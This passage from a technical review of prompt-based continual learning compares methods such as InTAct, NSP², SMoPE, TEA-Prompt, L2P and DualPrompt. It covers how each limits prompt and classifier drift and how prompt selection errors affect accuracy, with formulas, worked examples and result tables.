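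One explanation is that the stored statistics go out of date. HiDe-Prompt freezes each task's prompt, so an old class keeps the features that its statistics describe, provided the method selects the right prompt. With a shared prompt, the current prompt may no longer produce the features described by the mean recorded after task 1, in which case re-balancing trains the classifier on features that no real image has. If this happened on DomainNet and Cars, it is indirect evidence of drift in a shared prompt, at least at the high learning rates Thede and colleagues used. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two methods differ in other ways and results on Cars vary widely between runs.

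### When the classes stay and the domain changes

Masking and virtual outliers both assume that each task brings new classes. In domain-incremental learning the classes stay the same, so every new domain updates the same class weights and there is nothing to mask. Huang and colleagues say there is no obvious way to extend their method to this setting. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this setting that limits how far the classifier's scores can change for features like those of earlier domains.

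They start by splitting the drift in two. If an old image's feature moves from $z$ to $z'$ while the classifier's weights change from $W$ to $W'$ and its constants from $b$ to $b'$, its scores change by

$$(W'-W)z'+(b'-b)+W(z'-z)$$

The first two terms come from the classifier and the last from the prompt. To limit the classifier's contribution, the method records the range of each feature dimension after every domain, leaving out the top and bottom 5% of values. The protected region is the smallest box that contains the ranges from all earlier domains.

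Suppose a feature is a single number, and its protected range runs from 2 to 4. If training changes a class's weight by +0.1 and its constant by −0.3, the score changes by −0.1 at one end of the range and by +0.1 at the other. Because the change is linear, it can't be larger anywhere in between. The training penalty squares the changes at the two ends and adds them, which gives 0.02. For a feature of 10, far outside the range, the same update raises the score by 0.7, and the penalty doesn't include this change. The classifier can therefore adapt to a new domain whose features lie outside the protected range.

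With many numbers per feature, the two extremes still have exact formulas. Let $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ hold the lower and upper ends of the ranges, and split the change in class $i$'s weights into its positive part $\Delta w_i^+$ and the size of its negative part $\Delta w_i^-$. The smallest and largest changes in the score are

$$\underline{\delta}_i=\Delta w_i^+\cdot\underline{z}-\Delta w_i^-\cdot\overline{z}+\Delta b_i,\qquad \overline{\delta}_i=\Delta w_i^+\cdot\overline{z}-\Delta w_i^-\cdot\underline{z}+\Delta b_i$$

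The penalty is the average of $\underline{\delta}_i^2+\overline{\delta}_i^2$ over the $N$ outputs, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. Krukowski and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at most $\varepsilon$, no score inside the box can change by more than $\sqrt{N\varepsilon/\lambda}$. With 200 classes, $\lambda=1$ and a penalty of 0.001, that limit is about 0.45. Outside the box, the limit grows with distance from it.

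The guarantee covers only the classifier. To limit drift caused by the prompt, the method penalizes changes in the features of current images, but only in the numbers that fall inside the protected ranges. Two further penalties keep the box small. After the last domain of ImageNet-R, 96% to 97% of the numbers in old features still lay inside their ranges. But few features lay entirely inside, since at that rate about 27 of a feature's 768 numbers fall outside. Only the looser limit therefore applies to a typical old image.

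In an ablation on ImageNet-R, with CODA-Prompt as the base method, the full version scored 74.2%. Removing the classifier penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the feature penalty lowered it by 1.8. Drift in the classifier and in the features therefore both reduced accuracy, and limiting the classifier's drift helped more. Too strong a classifier penalty also reduced accuracy, because the classifier could not adjust to new art styles.

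How much InTAct helps depends on what the base method already does. It improved accuracy by 4.1 to 13.0 points when added to L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt. Added to KA-Prompt, a 2025 method for changing domains, it raised average accuracy over four image sets only from 71.3% to 71.9%, and it made no real difference on DomainNet. Krukowski and colleagues suggest that InTAct helps KA-Prompt less because KA-Prompt already averages its classifier weights during training, which slows classifier drift.

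## Keeping a shared prompt's effect steady

Correcting the classifier does not stop a shared prompt from changing the features the classifier uses. Researchers have tried four ways to let one prompt keep learning without disturbing the features of old images. They penalise changes to the prompt's values, block updates in harmful directions, train only a few prompt tokens for each image, or penalise changes in what each token adds to attention.

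### Penalising changes to the prompt's numbers

The oldest of these remedies gives every trained number an importance score, which estimates how much the old tasks depended on it, and makes important numbers costly to move:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(p_i-p_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the new task, $p_i$ is one number in the prompt, $p_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the previous task, $F_i$ is its importance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates the importance from the squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on old data. Synaptic intelligence (SI) tracks how much changes to each number reduced the loss during training. Both methods store one old value and one importance score for each number, which takes negligible memory for a prompt.

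In 2024, Thede and colleagues added both penalties to a shared prompt at the model's input. SI helped less than EWC, adding 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, EWC added 0.25 points and SI added 0.12. Only the gains on ImageNet-R are large enough to matter.

These figures are for each method's best prompt size. Across sizes, the penalties strongly reduced forgetting, but they also reduced adaptation. Thede and colleagues measure adaptation as the improvement in within-task accuracy over a classifier on unprompted features. With the penalties, the best results shifted towards larger prompts, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R a wider range of sizes worked well.

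Neither penalty enforces the affinity condition or the aggregation condition. Each measures importance by the effect on the model's final output, so it covers keys, values and later layers at once, but it penalizes changes to each number separately. Suppose an old query is (1, 1) and both numbers in a prompt key have an importance of 1. Moving the key by (0.5, −0.5) leaves the score unchanged, while moving it by (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by 1, yet the penalty is the same for both. The penalty therefore resists some harmless learning, and a strong enough gradient from the new task can still push the key in the harmful direction.

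### Projecting each update

A projection acts on directions instead of single numbers. NSP², the method that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains four prompt tokens in each of the 12 layers and removes most of the part of each update that would violate the two conditions. It works as follows:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. After each task, run its training images through the model once more. At each layer, stack the rows of $QW_K^{\top}$ from all images and heads into a matrix $J_1$, and the attention weights on the prompt into a matrix $J_2$.
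3. Add $J_1^{\top}J_1$ to a running total $C_1$ and $J_2^{\top}J_2$ to a running total $C_2$, then discard $J_1$ and $J_2$.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to each total. This gives a set of perpendicular directions and a singular value for each, which measures how much old data lies along it.
5. Keep the directions with the smallest singular values as the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$, and compute the projection matrices $B_1=U_1U_1^{\top}$ and $B_2=U_2U_2^{\top}$.
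6. While training on the next task, let the optimiser propose an update $G$ to the prompt, and apply $\Delta P=B_2\,G\,B_1$ instead.

The running totals are enough because $J^{\top}J$ has the same null space as $J$. Their size stays fixed however many images or tasks the model trains on. At each layer, $C_1$ has 768 × 768 entries and $C_2$ has 4 × 4, for a total of about 7.1 million across the model, compared with 36,864 in the prompt.

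Step 5 needs a rule for which singular values count as small, because none may be exactly zero. Lu and colleagues use the sharpest bend in the sorted values, the position $j$ where $\lambda_{j-1}-2\lambda_j+\lambda_{j+1}$ is largest. They found that an older rule for ordinary networks, which selects every value below some multiple of the smallest, was unsuitable for prompts. If the values are 100, 40, 5, 3, 2 and 1, the expression equals 25, 33, 1 and 0 at positions two to five. The bend is at the third value, so the last three directions stay free.

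With four prompt tokens, the rule can place the bend only at the second or third value, so it always leaves one or two directions free for the aggregation condition, even if the old images' attention weights use all four. Some drift in the values that old images receive is therefore inherent in the method.

The loss also includes the penalty that keeps the LayerNorm assumption approximately true:

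$$L_{\text{LN}}=\|\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|_1+\|\sigma_{\text{new}}-\sigma_{\text{old}}\|_1$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ hold the mean and standard deviation of each prompt vector, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values.

Finally, a trade-off weight $\eta$ lets some of the blocked update through. Each projection matrix $B$ becomes $\eta B+(1-\eta)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an update unchanged. Lu and colleagues set $\eta$ between 0.94 and 0.98. As they lowered it from 1, final accuracy first rose, because the model learned new tasks better, and then fell, because it forgot more. They tuned $\eta$ on a quarter of each image set's training data, which a model learning tasks one by one would not have in advance.

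The pseudo-code divides each projection matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is $\sqrt{R}$ for a projection onto $R$ directions. If $B_1$ leaves 100 directions free and $\eta=0.95$, a free direction keeps 0.95/10 + 0.05 = 0.145 of its proposed step and a blocked one keeps 0.05, about a third as much. The protection would then be looser than it would be without the division, when a blocked direction would move only a twentieth as far as a free one.

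### What the projection gains and costs

The table compares NSP² with the same deep prompt trained without protection. The rows with 50 and 100 tasks come from separate long-run experiments.

| Image set | Tasks | Accuracy, no protection | Accuracy, NSP² | Forgetting, no protection | Forgetting, NSP² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 87.27 | 91.74 | 12.33 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 82.36 | 89.89 | 17.36 | 4.91 |
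| ImageNet-R | 10 | 72.46 | 78.88 | 19.41 | 5.06 |
| DomainNet | 10 | 73.28 | 83.54 | 25.65 | 8.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 70.47 | 82.98 | 29.21 | 6.66 |
| ImageNet-R | 50 | 56.38 | 69.48 | 37.91 | 6.51 |
| DomainNet | 50 | 58.39 | 71.28 | 44.79 | 11.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 100 | 49.72 | 62.23 | 45.53 | 12.13 |
| DomainNet | 100 | 46.39 | 57.35 | 49.34 | 13.82 |

The projection changes only how the prompt is updated, not how the classifier is trained. On ten-task CIFAR-100 it removed 9 of the 12 points of forgetting, so most of the forgetting in this set-up came from prompt drift. The learning rate of 0.01 and the 100 passes through each task's data encourage drift, which may be why the result differs so much from OnePrompt's, where the prompt hardly moved.

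The affinity condition reduces forgetting the most. On ten-task CIFAR-100, the affinity projection $B_1$ alone cut forgetting from 12.33 to 6.91 points, and adding the aggregation projection and the LayerNorm penalty lowered it to 3.28. On DomainNet the figures were 25.65, 10.89 and 8.54. Every partial combination that Lu and colleagues tried led to more forgetting than the full method.

The training loss on the first two tasks stayed almost flat while the model learned later ones, so the projection protects old outputs. The remaining forgetting may come partly from the classifiers, because Lu and colleagues train a separate one for each task and join them at test time without making their scores comparable.

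The projection also makes new tasks harder to learn. A rough measure of this is the average of the best accuracy the model ever reached on each task. This equals the final accuracy plus $\frac{T-1}{T}$ times the forgetting, because forgetting leaves out the last of the $T$ tasks. On CIFAR-100, the unprotected prompt reached 98.4% with ten tasks and 99.1% with fifty, while NSP² reached 94.7% and 89.5%. Part of the gap may be misleading, since a prompt that can move freely may push new images away from the old classes, which makes a new task look easier at first. But the difficulty clearly grows with the number of tasks, as old data uses up more directions.

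In Lu and colleagues' results, NSP² without the trade-off weight lost to EvoPrompt, another prompt method, on three of the five long runs, although they write that it beat existing methods there. With 100 tasks on ImageNet-R, for example, it scored 59.97% and EvoPrompt 61.84%. Adding the weight raised NSP²'s scores by 1.1 to 2.9 points and put it ahead on all five runs, but also increased forgetting each time.

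The method worked less evenly on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Forgetting on ImageNet-R fell from 19.2 to 6.4 points, but on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 15.1 to 12.5. In the CLIP experiments, the prompts were in only the first three layers, and Lu and colleagues saw so much confusion between tasks that they also retrained the last layer of the image encoder with stored class statistics.

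### A looser projection

Qiao and colleagues project updates with their simpler condition, which leaves out the frozen attention matrices and the prompt's values. Their method therefore only approximates the affinity condition and does not address the aggregation condition. It still roughly halved forgetting in their 2024 experiments. The table lists final accuracy, then forgetting, for ten tasks and ten prompt tokens.

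| Image set and method | No protection | LAE | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, prompt tuning | 78.92 / 9.88 | 84.23 / 5.80 | 84.69 / 5.47 |
| CIFAR-100, prefix tuning | 77.04 / 11.32 | 85.03 / 5.97 | 85.35 / 5.75 |
| ImageNet-R, prompt tuning | 58.98 / 11.77 | 68.58 / 6.12 | 69.30 / 5.94 |
| ImageNet-R, prefix tuning | 58.95 / 13.13 | 70.86 / 6.28 | 71.04 / 6.09 |

LAE (2023) keeps a slowly moving average of the trained vectors alongside the current ones and combines the predictions of both. It does almost as well as the projection without using any information about old attention queries, so much of the benefit may come from limiting how far the prompt moves, whatever the direction. A projection that leaves the same number of directions free, but chooses them at random, would test this.

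Experiments by Lu and colleagues support this doubt. When they applied Qiao and colleagues' earlier version to their own deep prompt, forgetting on ten-task CIFAR-100 fell only from 12.33 to 11.98 points. On L2P, a method with a pool of prompts, it fell from 6.36 to 5.96, compared with 4.22 for NSP². The two groups used different versions of the method and different training lengths (100 passes through the data versus 5), so their results do not directly contradict each other.

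Qiao and colleagues use a threshold to balance forgetting against accuracy on new tasks. A stricter threshold reduces forgetting but also lowers accuracy on new tasks. With CLIP and known task identities, for example, their method had the lowest forgetting on CIFAR-100 (0.80 points), but EWC finished with higher accuracy (94.42% against 93.99%) despite more forgetting (1.22 points).

They also tested whether projection preserves abilities the model gained in pre-training, which the forgetting score doesn't cover. CLIP can classify images of classes it has never trained on by matching them with the class names. The original model classified 66.72% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. After training on ten tasks from ImageNet, its accuracy fell to 52.85% without the projection and 59.91% with it. When the model was instead trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75.42% to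 70.56% without the projection and 72.84% with it. The projection thus prevented about half of the loss, although the protected directions came from other images.

### Training only a few tokens

If a new image never trains some of the prompt tokens, those tokens can keep serving old images. SMoPE, the method in *One-Prompt Strikes Back*, puts 25 key-value pairs in each of the first six layers and uses five of them for each image. In every head it averages the attention queries of the image's tokens into one vector $\bar q$ and scores each prompt key $k_m$:

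$$\tilde s_m=\frac{\bar q\cdot k_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The five highest-scoring prompt tokens enter the attention computation, and the classification loss trains only those. All real tokens in the image use the same five scores.

Without a correction, many heads choose the same few tokens for nearly every task, which brings back the original problem. During training, SMoPE therefore lowers the score of any token that earlier tasks used more often than average. It subtracts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores run from 2 to 12 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, a popular token's score drops from 11 to 7, and a less-used token with a score of 8 beats it. As a result, new tasks train more of the less-used tokens.

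SMoPE applies this handicap only in training, so at test time a new image could switch back to popular tokens that were never trained on its task. A second loss term reduces this risk by raising the scores of the chosen tokens relative to the rest. A third term is meant to preserve the routing of old images. It uses the old keys of popular tokens in place of old queries and raises the attention share of the five tokens that score highest for each of these keys.

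This third term is weaker than it looks because it picks the top five with the current keys. It rewards a clear choice, whether or not that choice is the same as before. Each task starts with the old keys, so the term tends to reinforce the old choice, but nothing restores that choice once it has changed.

Of the two conditions, SMoPE comes closer to meeting the aggregation condition, because it leaves some tokens unselected. If no new image selects a token, the token's value gets no gradient, and old images that use it get the same value as before. The values of tokens that new images do select can drift freely. The keys of unselected tokens can also move, because the second loss term trains them. A small move can have a large effect, because an old image whose fifth and sixth scores are 3.00 and 2.99 may swap one token for another. A shared prompt with sparse selection can therefore have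 selection drift among its tokens.

An ablation on CUB-200 shows which parts matter. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain shared prefix | 75.23 |
| One score per prompt token for the whole image | 75.49 |
| Only the top five tokens | 79.12 |
| Handicap for popular tokens | 85.36 |
| Re-balanced classifier | 86.03 |
| All tokens active early in the first task | 86.27 |
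| Loss that favours the chosen tokens | 87.05 |
| Loss on old keys | 87.43 |

Spreading tasks over different tokens accounts for most of the gain. The handicap alone adds 6.2 points. The loss on old keys, the only part that explicitly protects old tasks, adds 0.4 points, about as much as the variation between runs.

Separation limits how much new tasks can reuse from earlier training. Each new image gets only five tokens, and the handicap steers it away from the tokens that earlier training developed most. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was highest at moderate values of $\varepsilon$ and fell when the handicap was too strong. Accuracy also fell when the prompt was lengthened beyond a certain point, since each token then trained on fewer images.

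A fixed number of tokens will eventually run short. On ImageNet-R, SMoPE finished at 80.09% with five tasks, 79.32% with ten, 77.81% with twenty and 75.54% with fifty. OVOR, which trains its whole prompt on every task, declined faster, from 75.81% to 65.84%. On CUB-200, however, SMoPE's set of active tokens grew as tasks arrived, and the SMoPE paper acknowledges that interference may return with longer task sequences.

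The SMoPE paper reports only accuracy. Bui and colleagues later reran SMoPE on ten tasks and measured forgetting of 4.57 points on CIFAR-100, 5.71 on ImageNet-R and 5.61 on CUB-200. They measured 76.70% accuracy on ImageNet-R, 2.6 points below the original result.

### Anchoring what each token contributes

TEA-Prompt, which Bui and colleagues published in 2026, lets keys and values change as long as their combined effect on old queries stays close to what it was. It uses the same prefix size as SMoPE and also scores each prompt token once per image, but it keeps all 25 tokens active. Each token gets a relevance between 0 and 1:

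$$\gamma_m=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar q\cdot k_m-\tau}{0.2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the fifth-highest score. The model multiplies the token's unnormalised attention weight by $\gamma_m$. The token with the fifth-highest score keeps half of its weight, and a token scoring 0.4 lower keeps about 12%.

This soft version avoids sudden swaps between the fifth and sixth tokens. Without classifier re-balancing, it scored 86.73% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.53% for a hard choice of the top five. About 70% of relevance values were below 0.1, but discarding the tokens with those values lowered the full method's accuracy by 0.6 points.

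The protection against drift relies on stored summaries of old queries. After each task, TEA-Prompt records the mean and variance of $\bar q$ for every class, in every head and every layer with a prefix, and saves a copy of the prompt. At each training step on a later task, it draws ten artificial queries for each old class from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. For each artificial query $\tilde q$, it compares what every prompt token contributes now with what the same token contributed in the saved copy:

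$$L_{\text{AD}}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum\gamma_m^{\text{old}}(\tilde q)\,\left\|w_mv_m-w_m^{\text{old}}v_m^{\text{old}}\right\|^2$$

The sum runs over layers, heads, prompt tokens and artificial queries. Here $v_m$ is the token's value, $w_m$ is its weight in a softmax over the prompt tokens alone, and $Z$ is a constant that averages the errors. The factor $\gamma_m^{\text{old}}$ makes errors count more for tokens that mattered to the old class and less for the rest.

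Suppose a token had a weight of 0.5 and a value of 2, so it contributed 1. If training changes the weight to 0.4 and the value to 2.5, the contribution is still 1, so the loss is zero even though the update breaks the affinity condition. TEA-Prompt approximates the combined result of the two conditions without requiring either one separately. It is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it would penalize two tokens for trading places even though every output stayed the same.

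Averaging the query discards less information here than in ordinary prefix tuning, because every real token in the image uses the same prompt scores, which depend only on $\bar q$. But the loss doesn't measure changes in the prompt's total share of attention. It also omits the factor $\gamma_m$, which the model applies when it processes an image, so a change in the keys can shift a token's relevance without directly affecting the loss.

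The stored statistics have to describe individual classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy without the anchoring loss was 89.25% and forgetting was 3.68 points. Storing one summary per task barely improved these to 89.74% and 3.57, while storing one per class gave 90.59% and 2.68. The relevance weights also matter. Treating all tokens equally gave 90.10% and 3.22, and reversing the weights, so that the loss protected the least relevant tokens most, gave 89.05% and 4.55, which is worse than no anchoring.

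Anchoring did not make new tasks harder to learn in this test. Average accuracy on each task just after training on it, calculated by adding nine tenths of the forgetting to the final accuracy, was 92.6% without the anchoring loss and 93.0% with it. Bui and colleagues did not test the loss separately on other image sets. On ImageNet-R they set its strength to 0.01, compared with 60 on CIFAR-100, because the raw loss is much larger on ImageNet-R, so its contribution there is unclear.

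The statistics take two numbers for each of 64 dimensions, 12 heads, 6 layers and 100 classes:

$$2\times64\times12\times6\times100=921{,}600$$

That is four times the size of the prompt. With the saved copy of the prompt, the total is 4.61 MB on CIFAR-100 and 8.29 MB on image sets with 200 classes. The prompt stays the same size as tasks arrive, but this memory and the computation for each training step grow with every class. Neither affects the model at test time.

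### Which approach protects best

On ten-task CIFAR-100, NSP² has the highest final accuracy of the three newer methods, but joint training, the upper bound, also scored higher in its set-up (93.87%) than in the other two papers (91.38%). The gap to joint training is therefore a fairer comparison than final accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Below joint training | ImageNet-R | Below joint training | Re-balances the classifier |
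|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSP² | 91.74 | 2.1 | 78.88 | 5.7 | No |
| SMoPE | 89.23 | 2.2 | 79.32 | 2.7 | Yes |
| TEA-Prompt | 90.59 | 0.8 | 77.40 | 4.7 | Yes |

The last column makes the ranking less clear. Without re-balancing, TEA-Prompt scored 87.37% on CIFAR-100 in a single run, 4.0 points below joint training, and its forgetting was 3.96 points. NSP² was 2.1 points below joint training and its forgetting was 3.28 points, even though Lu and colleagues measure forgetting from each task's best accuracy, which can only make the figure larger. Projection may therefore protect the prompt better than anchoring, and TEA-Prompt's lead may come from its corrected classifier. This is a guess, because Bui and colleagues left NSP² out of their comparison and the two groups used different backbones and training schedules. Testing it would require running both methods with the same classifier.

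## Separate prompts for each task, and the problem of choosing among them

A shared prompt drifts because every new task trains it. A method can avoid this by training a separate prompt for each task and freezing it afterwards. If each test input is labeled with its task, this eliminates forgetting. Otherwise the model has to choose a prompt, and its choice for an input from an earlier task can change as tasks accumulate, even though the prompts stay the same.

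### Zero forgetting when the task is named

Suppose a model trains a prompt $P_i$ and a classifier $W_i$ on task $i$, and then freezes both. When a test input $x$ arrives with the label "task $i$", the model computes the scores

$$W_i^{\top}\phi(x;P_i)$$

and picks the highest. The backbone $\phi$, the prompt and the classifier are the same after the last task as they were just after task $i$, so every input gets the same answer. It follows that $R_{T,i}=R_{i,i}$ for every task, every term in the forgetting score is zero, and $F=0$.

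This holds for any number of tasks, however different, and also for separate adapters or LoRA corrections. Progressive Prompts (2023), a method for language models, relies on it. The drawback is that old tasks can't improve either, whereas they improved slightly with Huang and colleagues' shared prompt.

In class-incremental learning nobody names the task. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *HiDe-PET*, split the problem into two steps:

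$$P(\text{class }j\text{ of task }i\mid x)=P(\text{task }i\mid x)\times P(\text{class }j\mid\text{task }i,\,x)$$

If a model infers the right task for 80% of images and classifies 95% of those correctly, separate classifiers give it an accuracy of 76%. Every wrong guess about the task is fatal, because the right class is not among the options. Most methods therefore use one classifier that compares all the classes, so an image with the wrong prompt can still get the right label. If a fraction $s$ of the images gets the right prompt, the overall accuracy is

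$$A=s\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-s)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the accuracies with the right and the wrong prompt. Imperfect selection costs $(1-s)(a_{\text{right}}-a_{\text{wrong}})$. That is a lot only if the model often picks the wrong prompt and the wrong prompts do much worse.

### How methods choose a prompt

The main selection methods all start by running the image through the backbone without a prompt, and they use the class token's final vector as the selection query, $q(x)$. Because the backbone is frozen, an image's query never changes.

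*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of these methods, L2P. It keeps a pool of prompts, each with a trained selection key. For each image, it selects the prompts whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to $q(x)$ and places them in front of the image tokens. A pool might hold 30 prompts of five tokens each, with five prompts chosen per image. Training adjusts the chosen prompts to reduce the classification error and pulls their keys towards $q(x)$. The classification loss doesn't reach the keys, as *CODA-Prompt* (2022) points out, so they learn to group similar images without any signal about which prompt classifies them best. L2P doesn't need to know the task boundaries, but it never freezes anything in the pool.

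If the task boundaries are known, L2P can spread tasks over different prompts. During training, it multiplies the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between each prompt's key and the image's query by how often earlier tasks used that prompt, then selects the prompt with the lower score. For example, a frequently used prompt at distance 0.2 with a frequency of 0.6 scores 0.12, and a rarer one at distance 0.5 with a frequency of 0.1 scores 0.05, so the new task trains the rarer prompt. At test time, L2P drops the frequency factor and selects the frequently used prompt for the same image because its key is closer, even though the image's task may never have trained that prompt.

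*DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates general knowledge from task knowledge. It uses prefix tuning with one general prompt that all tasks train, usually in the first two layers, and one task-specific prompt per task, usually in the next three. Each task-specific prompt has one selection key. The task is known during training, so the method uses that task's prompt and pulls its key towards the task's images. At test time, it uses the prompt whose key best matches the selection query.

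*S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022) addresses domain-incremental learning. For each domain, the method saves several typical selection queries, called centroids. A test image gets the prompt and classifier of the domain with the closest centroids. Choosing the wrong domain is less serious here than in class-incremental learning, because every domain's classifier contains the right class.

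CODA-Prompt replaces the choice with a mixture. It builds each image's prompt from a set of components:

$$p=\sum_{m}\alpha_m\,p_m$$

The weight $\alpha_m$ is the cosine similarity between the component's key and the selection query, after a trained vector rescales each entry of the query. These weights don't have to sum to one. Each new task adds components, and training updates only the new ones. Unlike L2P and DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt trains its keys with the classification loss.

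HiDe-Prompt, the method in *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2023), drops selection keys and trains a small output layer to infer the task. For each new task it does the following:

1. Record the distribution of each new class's unprompted features.
2. Start a new set of prompt vectors $e_t$ from a copy of the previous task's, and form the prompt $p_t=\alpha\sum_{i<t}e_i+(1-\alpha)e_t$, so that it builds on the frozen earlier ones.
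3. Train this prompt and the classifier on the new task's images.
4. Train the small output layer to name the task from unprompted features, using artificial features drawn from the recorded distributions for the old classes.
5. Re-balance the classifier over all classes, using artificial prompted features in the same way.

At test time, the model uses its output layer to predict which task an image belongs to, then processes the image again with that task's prompt. A single classifier chooses among all the classes.

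### Three ways an old image's prompt can change

When the backbone and prompts are frozen, an old image's feature can change only if the selection rule gives a different result for the same $q(x)$. This can happen in three ways.

If the selection keys keep training, as they do in L2P, an old image can get a different prompt. Suppose the image's selection query points straight ahead, with key A 25° to its right and key B 40° to its left, so the image gets prompt A. The queries of a later task's images point 10° to the left. They are 35° from A and 30° from B, so those images get prompt B, and training pulls key B towards their queries. When B is 15° from the old image's query, its cosine similarity to that query is 0.97, compared with 0.91 for A. The old image now gets prompt B, although its query and key A have not moved.

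In DualPrompt each key stops training when its task ends, but later tasks add rivals. An image from task 1 gets the right prompt after task $t$ only if

$$\cos(q,k_1)>\cos(q,k_j)\quad\text{for every }j=2,\dots,t$$

Each new task adds a key that an old image's own key must outmatch, and the earlier keys remain. An image matched to the wrong prompt therefore never gets the right one back, and selection accuracy on an old task can only fall or stay level. If each wrong key matched better than the right one on 7.4% of images, independently of the others, nine wrong keys would reduce selection accuracy to 50%. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) gives the example of a Persian cat whose features match the key for tabby cats.

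This kind of interference also affects new images. As soon as the model learns task 10, it can mistakenly choose any of the nine earlier prompts for an image from that task. Such an error lowers the task's initial accuracy and doesn't count as forgetting. A drop in selection accuracy therefore reflects both selection drift and errors that were there from the start.

In CODA-Prompt the mixture itself grows. Suppose an old image gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two components that existed when the model learned its task, and a later task adds a third component, to which the image gives a weight of 0.4. The prompt changes from

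$$0.9\,p_1+0.1\,p_2\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.9\,p_1+0.1\,p_2+0.4\,p_3$$

The old parameters are unchanged, but the prompt has moved by $0.4\,p_3$. If the components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the old prompt has length 0.91, so it has moved by 44% of its length. If nine later tasks each add a component with a weight of 0.4, the total movement is $0.4\times\sqrt9=1.2$, more than the length of the original prompt. This movement affects the attention layer like any other prompt update, so the old output is preserved if the added part meets the affinity and aggregation conditions.

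Dividing the weights by their sum would not help. The three weights would become 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29, so the new component would also shrink the share of the old ones.

Each new component changes a mixture of prompts a little, whereas a hard choice stays the same until it switches to another prompt. An image whose similarity to its own key is much higher than to any other may never change prompts, but one with similarities of 0.70 and 0.69 to its two closest keys can switch to an entirely different prompt after a tiny movement of a key.

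HiDe-Prompt is subject to several of these effects. It retrains its task-identification layer on every task, so the boundaries between old tasks can move, and each new task adds another to choose from. A later version, HiDe-PET, also changes the selection query by adding a small set of shared trained parameters to the backbone, so that the features used to identify tasks improve over successive tasks. To limit the resulting drift, it trains these parameters at a normal learning rate on the first task and at a much lower rate afterwards. With prefix tuning on ImageNet-R, this method identified the right task for 77.2% of images, compared with 75.9% when the parameters were frozen after the first task. On Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the figures were 69.4% and 68.4%.

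In DualPrompt, the feature of an image from an earlier task can drift, as with any shared prompt, even when the image gets the right task-specific prompt. Every task updates the general prompt in the early layers, so the image's token vectors have already changed when they reach the task-specific prompt.

### How often the choice is wrong, and what it costs

Selection errors are common. In a 2023 analysis of DualPrompt on ImageNet-R, *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning* found that the method always chose the correct prompt after the first task, when there was only one, but did so less than 50% of the time after the tenth. A 2026 study found that DualPrompt also chose correctly less than half the time on CIFAR-100.

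The 2023 analysis also tested whether this matters by running all the test images with each of DualPrompt's ten task-specific prompts in turn. The first task's prompt gave a final accuracy of 63.8%, and the second gave 66.9%. The other eight gave between 67.6% and 68.9%, although each was trained on different classes.

The analysis breaks these results down by task, which shows what a perfect selector would achieve. When every image uses the prompt from its own task, accuracy averages 69.6% over the ten tasks. The best single prompt, from task 8, averages 68.8% when used for every image, so perfect selection improves accuracy by less than a point in this experiment. Some tasks gain more than others. For example, images from task 4 score 68.4% with their own prompt and 63.0% with the prompt from task 10.

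The proposed explanation is that prefixes learn slowly because the gradient reaching the prefix values is multiplied by $\lambda$, the prompt's share of attention, which is usually small. The classifier then does most of the learning, and the prefixes for different tasks end up similar. This explanation is weaker for optimisers such as Adam, which largely cancel the overall scale of a gradient.

Prompts matter more when the classes are hard to tell apart. *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Gao, Cen and Chang, 2024) tested prompt selection on Cars, split into ten tasks. With one key per task, the model chose the right prompt for only 19.4% of images, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy was still 62.0%, so most of its correct answers must have come from images with the wrong prompt.

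Giving every class its own key doubled selection accuracy to 39.8% and raised final accuracy to 63.7%. When the test supplied the right prompt for every image, accuracy was 67.5%. Putting $s=0.194$, $a_{\text{right}}=67.5$ and $A=62.0$ into the formula for $A$ gives an accuracy of 60.6% with a wrong prompt. The formula then predicts a final accuracy of 63.4% for a selection accuracy of 39.8%, close to the measured 63.7%. If images that get the right prompt are no easier than the rest, as this calculation assumes, a wrong prompt lowered accuracy by about 7 points on Cars, and ten points of selection accuracy added about 0.7 points of final accuracy.

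Some wrong prompts are much worse than others. When Gao and colleagues deliberately gave images from tasks 2 to 10 the prompt from task 1, a version without their robustness training had only 48.8% accuracy on those tasks. The first task's prompt was also the worst to share in the ImageNet-R analysis. A selector that mistakenly picks a similar task does less harm than one that picks at random, because images that match another task's key probably resemble that task's images.

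### The collapse experiments

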